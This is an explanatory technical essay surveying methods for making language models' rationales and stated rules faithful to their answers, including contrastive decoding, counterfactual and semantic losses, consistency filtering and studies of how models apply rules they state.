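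Training a student model on a teacher's answers and rationales can go wrong in two ways. The teacher's rationales might not support its answers, in which case the student learns that the two are unrelated. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Even if the rationales are good, the student might ignore them and use a shortcut from question to answer. An Amazon Science article on this research gives the example of answering "who?" questions with the first name in a document, which is right surprisingly often.

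The remedy for the teacher is contrastive decoding. The teacher, a 20-billion-parameter open model called GPT-NeoX, receives a question with its correct answer and writes a rationale one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary greedy decoding picks the most probable token each time. Contrastive decoding also computes how probable each token would be if the prompt contained a wrong answer, or no answer, and picks the token with the highest value of

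log P(token | correct answer) + log [P(token | correct answer) / P(token | wrong answer)].

The first term keeps the text fluent, and the second favours tokens that are more likely with the correct answer in the prompt than with the wrong one. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.4 with either answer, while "spine" has 0.2 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Greedy decoding picks "the", but the contrastive rule picks "spine", which scores −0.22 compared with −0.92 for "the".

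One of the questions was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With greedy decoding, the teacher model's rationale was that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. With contrastive decoding, it was that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. Human judges found that 48% of greedy rationales supported the answer, compared with 58% when the contrast was with an empty answer and 63% when it was with a wrong one. The judges agreed with one another only moderately well.

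The remedy for the student is a counterfactual objective. The teacher first writes a rationale for a wrong answer, as though that answer were correct. The student then reads the question and this rationale, and has to give the wrong answer. Its total loss is the sum of

factual loss = −log P(rationale, correct answer | question)

counterfactual loss = −log P(wrong answer | question, rationale for the wrong answer).

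The counterfactual loss covers only the answer, so the student is not trained to write bad rationales. The same question appears in training with different answers, so the student has to use the rationale to predict which one to give.

Wang and colleagues put the keyword "[Factual]" or "[Counterfactual]" in front of each example to avoid confusing the student. But the student could learn to use the rationale only in examples marked "[Counterfactual]" and keep using the shortcut for ordinary questions. Experiments can show whether this happens.

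Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter student models on four datasets of questions that require background knowledge. They measured how much each rationale improved a simulator's predictions of the student's answers. Contrastive rationales generally improved the predictions more than greedy ones, and the counterfactual loss improved them further. The students' accuracy stayed about the same.

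They also edited the rationales by replacing half of the tokens at random and feeding the result back to the student. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, this lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by only 1.1 points, so its answers mostly did not depend on its rationales. Students trained with contrastive rationales lost more accuracy, and those trained with the counterfactual loss lost more still, which suggests that the loophole does not explain the whole effect. These students also gained more when given the teacher's rationale for the correct answer. This result is weaker evidence, because the teacher was given the correct answer and its rationale may reveal it.

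The student trained on human rationales was also the most accurate, by a small margin. Wang and colleagues think it had learned to produce rationales and answers more independently, and so was freer to use shortcuts. Larger students were likewise more accurate and less faithful, plausibly because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

### The price of following rationales

SCOTT's teacher writes its rationales from a given answer, and newer experiments give conflicting results on whether this helps. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares students trained on maths solutions written with and without access to the answer. Students trained on the solutions written with access learned to state an answer early and then justify it, even on new problems where they weren't given the answer. But *Can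 MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that training on rationales written from the correct label raised the rate at which a model's decisions matched its rationales by about 9 points. RL that rewarded only the answer did about 7 points worse than this training, because it gave full reward to correct answers with contradictory rationales.

These findings are compatible because a rationale written to fit a known answer makes that answer easy to predict but poorly describes how someone would find it.

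A student model that follows its rationales will also follow bad ones. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) strengthens the answer's dependence on the rationale at inference time rather than during training, and warns that this may amplify errors in the rationale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) trains the student to correct wrong rationales, which is nearly the opposite of how SCOTT uses them. This should help accuracy, but a model that corrects its rationale before answering no longer answers as the rationale implies.

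### FRODO's three-part loss

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, divided the work between two small models in a system called FRODO. One writes the rationale, and DPO trains it to prefer correct rationales to irrelevant ones and to ones that lead to another answer. The other reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

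- an answer loss, −log P(correct answer | question, correct rationale);
- a counterfactual loss, −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual rationale), much like SCOTT's;
- a margin loss, max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the model's score for the correct answer after the correct rationale minus its score for the same answer after the counterfactual one.

The margin loss penalises an answer that stays put when the rationale changes. If the model gives "yes" a score of 5 after either rationale, the gap is 0 and the loss is 1. The loss disappears once the gap reaches 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would penalise the gap that Paul and colleagues say they want to widen, so it is presumably a slip.)

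When the rationale given to the answering model was replaced with one for an altered question, accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 32.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning on rationales and by 39.9 points with FRODO. On a second dataset, the falls were 29.2 and 31.2 points. Removing the counterfactual loss undid more of the gain than removing the margin loss.

A bigger fall suggests that the answers depend more on the rationale, but a more accurate model also has further to fall. FRODO's accuracy on StrategyQA was 82.1%, against 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and this gap may explain some of the difference in how far they fell. Paul and colleagues also accept that their measure does not evaluate the model's internal reasoning.

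### SELOR: predicting only through a rule

All of these losses encourage the answer to depend on the explanation. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022) built that dependence into the model's architecture in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*. Their system, SELOR, replaces the final prediction layer of an existing network, such as BERT (a Google text model from 2018), with a generator that picks a logic rule. For a glowing review of a dentist, the generator picked the condition that the review contains "amazing", "relaxing", "comfortable" and "enjoyable". The system then predicts the answer from that condition alone.

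If x is the input, α is the condition and y is the answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | α) × p(α | x), summed over the possible conditions α.

The full formula has another factor for human preferences about the form of the rules, which in the experiments only restricts which conditions are allowed. It matters that p(y | α) does not contain x, because otherwise, as Lee, Yi and colleagues point out, the model could predict the answer directly from the input and attach a rule that played no part in the prediction.

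The value of p(y | α) comes from the training data. It is roughly the share of examples satisfying α that have the label y, with an adjustment for rare conditions:

p(y | α) ≈ (number satisfying α with label y + β) / (number satisfying α + Kβ),

where K is the number of possible answers and β is a constant that the system learns. Suppose β is 1 and there are two possible answers. A condition that fits two reviews, both positive, predicts "positive" with a probability of only 3/4. A condition that fits 1,000 reviews, of which 900 are positive, predicts it with a probability of about 0.9. There were more than six trillion possible conditions, so a separate network learned to estimate these numbers from a sample of about 10,000. Training then pushes the generator towards conditions that are true of the input and make the correct answer probable.

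SELOR performed almost as well as the unmodified networks, averaging 77.97 on a standard measure over five combinations of dataset and network, compared with their 77.98. Nine people judged its explanations good for 94% of restaurant and business reviews and 91% of census records. Those ratings measure plausibility, which SELOR was meant to improve by using only rules that hold across the data.

The factorisation guarantees that the answer follows from the chosen rule, and anyone can check how well that rule holds in the data. But it gives no similar guarantee about how the rule is chosen, p(α | x). The generator chooses the rule using the last hidden layer of a deep network, which may already encode the answer. If that layer encodes that a review is positive, based on its general tone, the generator can pick any condition that is true of the review and predicts "positive". The input can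 therefore still affect the answer through the choice of rule, even though the restriction removes its direct effect.

Lee, Yi and colleagues noticed that "vegas" often appeared in the rules for one group of mostly positive reviews, although the word has no obvious connection to sentiment. The rules didn't show why it was useful to the network. When the researchers banned the word, the generator sometimes replaced it with "las" or left the slot empty. In other cases it chose a more meaningful word, and for one review without clear signs of sentiment, the prediction became wrong.

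A SELOR rule also doesn't reliably predict the model's other answers. The rule that "awesome" and "tasty" together mean a positive review covers only 0.37% of inputs. If a review contains those words but also "not" and "bland", the generator could pick a rule based on the latter pair and predict "negative". Each answer agrees with the rule chosen for it, but the model may give a different answer on another review that satisfies the same rule's condition.

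### CREST: checking a rationale with more questions

*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) describes CREST, a method for training a model on its own rationales. CREST uses further questions about the rationales to find those that hold up beyond a single answer. Earlier methods of this kind kept any rationale that led to the correct answer, even by luck.

In CREST, the model writes 16 rationales for each multiple-choice question. It then uses each rationale to answer follow-up questions, one per option, about whether that option is correct. With F options and a tolerance of t, CREST keeps a rationale if it leads to the correct answer to the original question and to at least F − t correct follow-up answers. CREST trains the model on the kept rationales with SFT, then uses DPO on a mixture of pairs in which the preferred rationale did better on the original question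 or on the follow-ups.

On CommonsenseQA, about 60% of the rationales that led to a wrong answer still got exactly three of the five follow-ups right. This would be expected of a rationale that clearly supports one wrong option, since it gets the follow-ups wrong for that option and the correct one, but right for the other three. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak acknowledge that a plain count of correct follow-ups treats all the options alike, though a rationale that identifies the correct option is more informative.

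The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after different kinds of training.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales filtered by the original answer | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Rationales also filtered by follow-ups | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Full CREST, with DPO | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Correct labels only, no rationales | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

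The follow-ups helped on all three datasets. But on ReClor, a set of logic problems from graduate entrance exams, training on the labels alone beat CREST by about eight points. Shortcuts may partly explain the gap. Giving the follow-up pairs more weight in DPO lowered accuracy on the easy part of ReClor's test set, which consists of questions with known biases, and raised it on the hard part.

CREST compares the follow-up answers with the correct answers rather than with the answers the model would have given. It therefore applies the answer loss to more questions and adds no consistency loss. The filter would reject a rationale that faithfully recorded mistaken reasoning.

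### One reasoning sequence for both outputs

Cahlik and colleagues had a remedy for their models that explained the decision tree correctly and answered at random. The model first writes a short reasoning sequence, which records the intermediate decisions in compressed form. For a mortgage application, the whole sequence might be "1,0,0,0,1". The model then receives the command "ANSWER" or "EXPLAIN" and responds using the input x and the sequence R:

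answer = model(x, R, "ANSWER")

explanation = model(x, R, "EXPLAIN")

The model produces the answer and the explanation separately, without seeing one when it produces the other, so the explanation cannot be written to justify the answer. Training covers the sequence as well as both outputs.

On the decision tree, agreement between answers and explanations rose from about half to at least 99.5% for all five models. Answer accuracy rose to between 71.5% and 87.5%, while explanation accuracy fell to the same level from at least 97.5%. The fall is partly due to compression, since the full explanations worked through each comparison in more detail. But a faithful explanation should also reflect mistakes in the reasoning, and in Llama 3 8B the explanations repeated every intermediate decision in the reasoning sequence, including the mistakes. On the mortgage task, where the models made few mistakes,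 agreement was perfect and accuracy was at least 97%.

Cahlik and colleagues checked that the outputs depend on the sequence by randomly flipping decisions in it, again in Llama 3 8B. Almost all of the changes carried over into both the answers and the explanations. They suspect that the model first learns to write accurate sequences, and that copying from them is then easier than working out an explanation from scratch.

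The answer and the explanation agree because they have a common source, so editing the explanation would not change the answer. That source is also unexplained, much like the choice of rule in SELOR. A model could compute "1,0,0,0,1" in some way that has little to do with comparing incomes and loan terms, and losses on its text would not detect this. This is one reason to consider losses on hidden states. The tasks also suited the method, because the researchers knew the tree and could supply the correct sequence for every training input. Nobody can do that for most questions people ask a language model. Cahlik and colleagues suggest extending the method to ordinary written-out reasoning and adding a loss that directly penalises mismatches between the reasoning, the answer and the explanation.

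## Making answers follow the rule the model has stated

In Sherburn and colleagues' work, GPT-3 classified strings by rules it could not state. The reverse failure, in which a model states a good rule and then misapplies it to a new input, is also common. One possible fix is to train the model so that its answers follow the rule it stated. This is fine when the rule is right, but a model that strictly follows the false rule "all birds can fly" will say that penguins fly.

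### Good rules, badly applied

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, measured how well models find rules separately from how well they apply them. They showed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a few examples of a task and asked for the rule behind them. The model proposed five rules at a time, and an ordinary computer program tested each one on the examples. The researchers then showed the model the best rule and the examples that rule got wrong, and asked it to revise the rule. The process stopped when a rule fitted every example, or after three rounds.

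They used four sets of tasks:

- In ACRE, the model works out which objects set off a machine, from six trials.
- In MiniSCAN, it translates commands in made-up words such as "dax" into sequences of colours, from 14 examples. The rule is a small grammar.
- In List Functions, it finds the operation that turns one list of numbers into another, such as keeping only the first item.
- In MiniARC, it finds the change that turns one five-by-five coloured grid into another.

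In 85% of MiniSCAN tasks, GPT-4 wrote a grammar that gave the right output for all ten new commands when a parser applied it. When GPT-4 applied the same grammars itself, it got all ten right in almost none of the tasks. Asking it to reason step by step did not close the gap. Other models of the time had similar trouble. The table shows the share of new inputs that were answered correctly when a program applied each model's rules and when the model applied them itself.

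| Model | ACRE: program / model | MiniSCAN: program / model | List Functions: program / model | MiniARC: program / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.5% / 65.0% | 29.3% / 3.0% | 42.2% / 36.8% | 4.6% / 3.1% |
| Claude 2 | 79.2% / 75.8% | 41.2% / 4.0% | 42.8% / 36.0% | 7.2% / 3.1% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 64.5% / 59.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.2% / 7.1% | 2.1% / 1.7% |

The gap is small on ACRE, where applying the rule only means checking whether one of the listed objects is present, and very large on MiniSCAN, where the model has to apply the grammar to its own intermediate results. Much of the problem may therefore be that these models were bad at long, exact computations in general. Qiu and colleagues did not expect a language model to match a parser, but the size of the drop still surprised them.

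When GPT-4 answered without stating a rule, it got 61.7% of the MiniSCAN commands right, but never all ten in any task. Someone who had worked out the grammar would tend to get all or few of them right, so GPT-4 probably reached many of its correct answers some other way.

GPT-4 tended to add an exception to a failing rule instead of starting again. In one case it began with "remove the value 2" and changed this to removing 6 if the list contained it, and 2 otherwise. Like replacing "contains a digit" with a list of strings, this improves the fit to the examples without getting any closer to the real rule.

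### Evidence from newer models

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, on a text adventure called Hero's Journey. The player has to defeat a guardian and can read accounts of earlier warriors who each beat a different one. The right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, but the game never states the rule. In one version, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour, so a guardian who is a ranger and a berserker can be defeated only with a colossal grey weapon. In half of the eight tasks, the rule concerns a hidden step, such as a ritual before buying the weapon.

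A second model scored each player's statement of the rule from 0 to 2. Zheng and colleagues also scored how efficiently the player won. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player needed t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

and a player who runs out of attempts scores 0. With nine possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.44 and on the ninth 0.

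Models that stated the rules better tended to play more efficiently. Over the 48 combinations of model and task, the Spearman correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 on the hidden-step tasks, a correlation that could be due to chance. For the seven people who played, it was 0.85.

An easy task would raise both scores, so a correlation like this doesn't show that the models used their stated rules. Some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well while stating the rule wrongly. On one of the weapon tasks, Zheng and colleagues varied how many accounts the player could read. Efficiency rose and fell with the chance of winning by copying a weapon from the accounts, even though more accounts gave more information about the rule.

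They also asked two of the models for the right weapon or step without having them play. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions was higher than its efficiency in the game by 0.10 on the weapon tasks and 0.27 on the hidden-step tasks. So it often gave the right answer when asked but did not act on it at the first attempt in the game. Qwen 3.5 27B had a similar gap of 0.20 on the weapon tasks. On the hidden-step tasks it did better in the game, where it could try things out.

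Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, put the rule in the prompt so that the model didn't have to find it. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

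They also had models write a rule and then apply it. For example, a model had to write the formula (a − b − c) × d for a word problem about a woman who sells the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with. It then had to use that formula to find the revenue of a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen 3 32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 such problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits.

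I don't think we can learn much about stated rules from this last drop, because the model was bad at arithmetic with huge numbers. It scored 43.5% on those problems when it used its formula and 45.3% when it had the same labelled quantities but no formula.

In a more revealing experiment, they gave the model a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and told it to record every step. For 55900 + 40560, Qwen 3 32B's recorded steps lead to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its final step. The model was evidently adding the numbers in some other way and writing out the procedure alongside. Somov and colleagues found much the same when they edited the structures that models write before deciding.

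These were all open models well behind the best of 2026, and Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. A stronger model with a calculator would probably do far better on these tasks. Still, the results show that giving a model a correct rule isn't enough to make it follow the rule.

Training on the steps helps somewhat. Barman and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the question about positive numbers, using sequences of up to 40 numbers. Some models learned only the answers, while others also learned to write the running verdict after each number. The models that wrote running verdicts stayed accurate on longer sequences, but their accuracy eventually collapsed too.

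The "Kripkean" in their title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums fit "plus", but they also fit "quus", which matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the sums don't show which rule the person meant. Similarly, if a model has trained on sequences of up to 40 numbers, its training examples fit both the scanning rule and many rules that stop working at 41.

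### Explanation-consistency fine-tuning

Ordinary questions don't need long calculations, so a model that contradicts its own explanation there has less of an excuse. Chen and colleagues tried to correct this with explanation-consistency fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that follow from a stated rule. They built the data as follows:

1. They took a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "All birds can fly."
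2. GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions that the explanation settles, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. Claude 2 answered each follow-up in line with the explanation: all birds can fly, so penguins can fly.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B on the follow-up questions with their explanations and answers.

The instructions told Claude 2 to stick to the explanation even if its claims were wrong, and to answer "unknown" if the explanation didn't settle the question. One worked example in the prompt starts from "omnivores can use chopsticks" and concludes that pigs can use them. So the data deliberately include false answers that follow from false rules.

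The instructions also told Claude 2 not to mention the original question. Each training example is therefore self-contained, and the model never sees the question about sparrows when it learns to say that penguins can fly. In the schematic objective, this is an answer loss plus a rule loss, with targets chosen to agree. No term compares the model's own rule with its own answers, so the model has to learn to make them agree from many separate examples.

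To measure consistency, Chen and colleagues had the trained model explain its answers to test questions, and GPT-4 wrote new follow-up questions. Claude 2, acting as the simulator, predicted the model's answers to the follow-ups, and consistency is the share it predicted correctly. The researchers also compared Claude 2 with six people on 100 follow-ups. Claude 2 agreed with the people 73.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

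The comparison model was the same LLaMA 2, fine-tuned on the same datasets without the follow-ups. Of the four training datasets, three are medical and one, StrategyQA, contains general yes-or-no questions.

| Test questions | Consistency without follow-up training | Consistency with it |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| MedQA, follow-ups on underlying medical facts | 60.8% | 73.1% |
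| MedQA, follow-ups on diagnosis and treatment | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| MedMCQA | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Average of these four | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of seven unseen datasets, related questions | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Average of seven unseen datasets, rephrased questions | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Chen and colleagues report a gain of 10.0% on the four training datasets and 4.5% on the seven unseen ones. These are relative gains, equal to about 6.6 and 3.4 percentage points. In their results, consistency fell from 73.9% to 72.3% on rephrased questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, although they write that it improved on every dataset for both kinds of follow-up.

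After training, average accuracy rose by two to three points on both groups of datasets, despite the false answers in the training data. Accuracy fell on three of the seven unseen datasets.

One problem with the experiment is that Claude 2 both wrote the training answers and predicted the answers in the test. The trained model may partly have learned to draw conclusions the way Claude 2 does, which would make it easier for Claude 2 to predict. A further experiment avoided this problem by having LLaMA 2 write its own training data. Consistency on StrategyQA still rose, by 4.4% compared with about 10% in the main experiment. But accuracy fell by 5.4%, perhaps because a small model makes more mistakes when it works out what an explanation implies.

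Unlike Mayne and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also don't subtract a baseline for predictions made without the explanation. Consistency could therefore rise just because the model's answers became more accurate and easier to guess. But the gains in consistency had almost no correlation with the gains in accuracy, which is some evidence against this.

### Following rules or narrowing them

The model's score could go up because it has learned to apply its rules more reliably, or to state rules that cover fewer cases.

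In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question was whether a fourth season of *The Flash* was in production. The comparison model explained that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, but its answers about other shows contradicted this every time. The model trained on follow-ups explained that the network had renewed *The Flash* for a seventh season, and this explanation had a consistency of 0.74. The second explanation is better, but it is hardly a rule, because it implies almost nothing about other shows.

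Another question was whether *Avengers: Age of Ultron* came out after *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*. Both models gave the release years, 2015 and 2014. Here the explanation stayed essentially the same, but the answers to related questions changed, which raised consistency from 0.06 to 0.95.

Chen and colleagues did not count how often each kind of change occurred, and their measure can't separate the two. GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that can be answered from the explanation, so a narrow explanation gets narrow questions. They found no correlation between consistency and explanation length, but this doesn't rule out narrowing, since a narrow explanation can be long.

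The way the data was built gives some reason to expect the model to apply its stated rules better. In the prompt's worked examples, the answers repeat the general rule and apply it to a new case, as in the omnivore example. None of them replaces a broad rule with a narrower one.

However, Chen and colleagues also found that consistency rose by about 6% on questions the model answered correctly, but by only about 1% on those it got wrong. The answers in the training data follow false rules as strictly as true ones, so a model that had learned to follow its explanations, whether true or false, should have improved on both. They suggest that the questions it got wrong were beyond its knowledge, so it made things up inconsistently.

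Researchers could take the comparison model's explanations and follow-up questions, and check whether the model trained on follow-ups gives answers that fit those explanations better than the comparison model's own answers do. Because the explanations would be fixed, the trained model could not improve this score by writing narrower ones. It would also help to report how many follow-ups each explanation settles, since "all birds can fly" settles many more than "sparrows can fly". The same concern will apply to any method that uses a simulator's success as a reward.

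### Keeping only the pairs that agree

Chen and colleagues needed other models to write the consistent answers. A model can also write its own if researchers discard the cases where it contradicts itself.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2024) addresses a simpler kind of contradiction. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li and colleagues call the first type of question a generator query and the second a validator query. A model is consistent if it approves the answers it gave.

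A model that approves everything would pass this test perfectly. To prevent this, on some tasks they asked for a deliberately wrong answer half of the time. Let r be 1 if the prompt asks for a right answer and −1 if it asks for a wrong one, and let v be 1 if the validator says "True" and −1 if it says "False". Then

a pair is consistent if r = v,

and a model that always says "True" scores only 50%. On the other tasks the validator chooses between two texts in random order, with the same effect.

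In one task, the model is given 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and must change one number so that the left side equals 52. The model being trained, a 30-billion-parameter open model called Alpaca, wrote 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61. Acting as the validator, it then correctly judged that this does not equal 52. The filter removes this answer and judgment as inconsistent if the prompt asked for a right answer, but keeps them if it asked for a wrong one.

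The model then trains on the pairs that remain, so as to maximise

log P(answer | generator query) + log P(verdict | validator query).

This is ordinary SFT, and it needs no correct answers from outside. After one round, the improved model produces new pairs, and more of them pass the filter. Li and colleagues then train the original model again on this larger set.

The headline result is a rise in average consistency from 60% to 93% across six tasks. The 60% comes from an evaluation without step-by-step reasoning on the arithmetic tasks. With that reasoning, the untrained model scored 65.1%, which is the fairer starting point. Consistency rose to 85.9% after one round of training, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. Training on all the pairs without the filter left consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement came from filtering the pairs.

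Consistency also rose on new material, from 66% to 87% on unfamiliar writing styles and from 71% to 86% on a different set of factual questions.

A filter like this can't catch a wrong answer that the model also approves, so in principle the model could become very consistent about its mistakes. But both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate on average, presumably because a contradiction between them is a sign that one is wrong.

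These pairs consist of an answer and a verdict on that answer, so no general rule is involved. Researchers could apply the same filter to rules by keeping the cases where a model's answer follows from a rule it stated elsewhere. This would work only if the model already follows its rules some of the time. It would also favour narrow rules, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues' measure does.

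### Deriving the examples from the rule

*ItD* (2024), short for "Induction through Deduction", starts from rules and uses them to create examples. It does this because finding a rule from examples is hard for a model, but making up examples that follow a given rule is easier.

The model first looks at some examples of a task and proposes rules for them, many of which will be wrong. For each proposed rule f, it then makes up an input x and works out the output y that the rule gives. This amounts to sampling from

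P(x, y, f) = P(f) × P(x | f) × P(y | x, f).

When the model derives new examples from its rule, the rule is right for those examples even if it was wrong for the original ones. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the rule from the new examples. Chen and colleagues similarly treat "all birds can fly" as true and derive an answer about penguins, but they train their model to give the derived answers rather than to state the rule.

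During training, the model sees only one example at a time. To combine n examples when it is looking for a rule, it uses

P(f | all n examples) ∝ P(f | example 1) × … × P(f | example n) / P(f)^(n − 1).

The division is needed because each factor already includes the rule's prior probability. Without it, the prior would be counted n times, which would favor common rules.

The experiments measured how well ChatGPT could apply the resulting rules to new inputs. For Llama 2 7B, on 24 tasks in which the rule is an instruction for turning one short text into another, the score rose from 13.2 to 38.7 out of 100. Qiu and colleagues' method, which refines the rules without training, gave 28.7. On List Functions, with the larger model Mixtral, the score rose only from 18.6 to 21.6.

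The modest result on lists may be partly due to how ChatGPT applied the rules. Even when given human-written rules, it scored just 37.1 on List Functions. So ChatGPT often got the output wrong even with a correct rule, which is the gap that Qiu and colleagues found. The same weakness can affect the training data, since a model that misapplies a rule will derive wrong outputs from it. Using ChatGPT to derive the training examples raised the two trained scores by a further 2.3 points each.

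The method makes a model better at stating rules that fit examples. None of these scores compares the trained model's rules with its own answers, so they don't show whether the model would follow the rules it states.

### A loss computed from logic

SFT on consistent examples penalises contradictions only indirectly. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) put the rule into the loss and call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. Their starting point was that LLaMA 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

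The method needs a set of facts and a set of logical rules that connect them. For each statement in a rule, the model gets a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and the probability that it answers "true" counts as its degree of belief. If pⱼ is this probability for statement j, the loss for a rule α is

semantic loss = −log Σ [product of pⱼ for each true statement × product of (1 − pⱼ) for each false one],

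where the sum runs over every combination of true and false that the rule allows. The sum is the total probability that the model's beliefs obey the rule, on the assumption that the separate answers are independent. The loss is zero if the model is certain to obey it.

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal". Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal". (These numbers are made up.)

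| Flower? | Mortal? | Does the rule allow it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| True | False | No | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| False | True | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| False | False | Yes | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

The probabilities of the allowed rows add up to 0.37, so the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99 with natural logarithms. If p is the probability of "flower" and q is the probability of "mortal", the loss simplifies to −log(1 − p(1 − q)).

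Raising q to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 would cut it to 0.07, so the model could reduce the loss about as much by classifying daffodils as not flowers. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, raises q and lowers p at the same time. At the starting point, a small increase in q reduces the loss slightly more than an equal decrease in p.

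The supplied facts can prevent training from fixing the mismatch the wrong way. If the data record that a daffodil is a flower, only the first row satisfies both the fact and the rule. The loss becomes −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and falls only when p or q rises. The ten strings posed the same ambiguity, and resolving it also required an outside reference to determine which side of a mismatch should change.

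The truth table for a rule with K statements has 2ᴷ rows. One example from Calanzone and colleagues, about why melting ice keeps its mass, has five statements and so 32 rows. Tables for longer rules quickly become impractical to write out, so they compile each rule into a circuit, a compact network of additions and multiplications that gives the same sum. Compiling a rule and computing its loss took about 2.5 milliseconds. Because the circuit is differentiable, training can pass the error back through it to the model's parameters, which is hard to do with an external logic solver.

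They report that models trained this way beat ones that rely on a solver to correct their answers. When few facts were available for training, these models were also more accurate and consistent than models fine-tuned on the facts alone. The loss can combine many kinds of rule, whereas earlier methods each dealt with one, such as negation.

The rules come from a database, however, not from the model. To use the semantic loss on a rule the model has stated, someone would have to translate the model's sentence into logic. "All birds can fly" is easy to translate into one implication for each bird. For penguins, the model could then reduce its loss by claiming that they fly or by denying that they are birds. If the database also recorded that penguins are birds and cannot fly, no set of answers would satisfy both the rule and the database, and the only solution would be to drop the rule. Training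 with the semantic loss cannot do that, because it adjusts the model's answers and treats the rule as fixed.

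## Training a model to report the numerical weights behind its choices

Working out what a list of numerical weights implies takes only arithmetic, whereas working out what "all birds can fly" implies for penguins takes a simulator or a translation into logic. If a model states how much floor area and natural light count when it chooses between condos, anyone can calculate which of two condos it should pick. In *Self-interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with rules of this kind. After fine-tuning on choices alone, both models could report the weights behind those choices moderately well. A second round of fine-tuning, on accurate reports, brought the reported weights closer to the actual ones. GPT-3, by comparison, had mostly failed to state its rules about words even after training on explanations.

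### Choices without visible weights

Plunkett and colleagues set up 100 decision contexts. Each pairs a character with something to choose, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Jason Bourne choosing a central vacuum system, and each kind of option has five attributes. For every context they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character's utility for an option x, a score for how much the character likes it, is

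U(x) = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The character prefers the option with the higher utility.

The researchers then trained each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 5,000 choices generated from the weights. Each example described two options and gave the right answer as a single letter, "A" or "B". The examples never included the weights, so the model had to learn them from the choices.

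The characters keep the contexts apart and avoid a clash with earlier training that teaches chat models to deny having preferences. They don't seem to matter much otherwise. Plunkett and colleagues later ran similar experiments in which the model chose for itself, and got similar results.

### Two condos

An invented example with three attributes shows how the arithmetic works. This buyer likes light and dislikes high ceilings.

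| Attribute | Range | Weight | Condo A: value, scaled, contribution | Condo B: value, scaled, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 500–1,500 sq ft | 40 | 1,300, 0.8, 32 | 700, 0.2, 8 |
| Natural light | 0–10 hours a day | 100 | 3, 0.3, 30 | 8, 0.8, 80 |
| Ceiling height | 8–12 ft | −60 | 9, 0.25, −15 | 11, 0.75, −45 |
| Utility | | | 47 | 43 |

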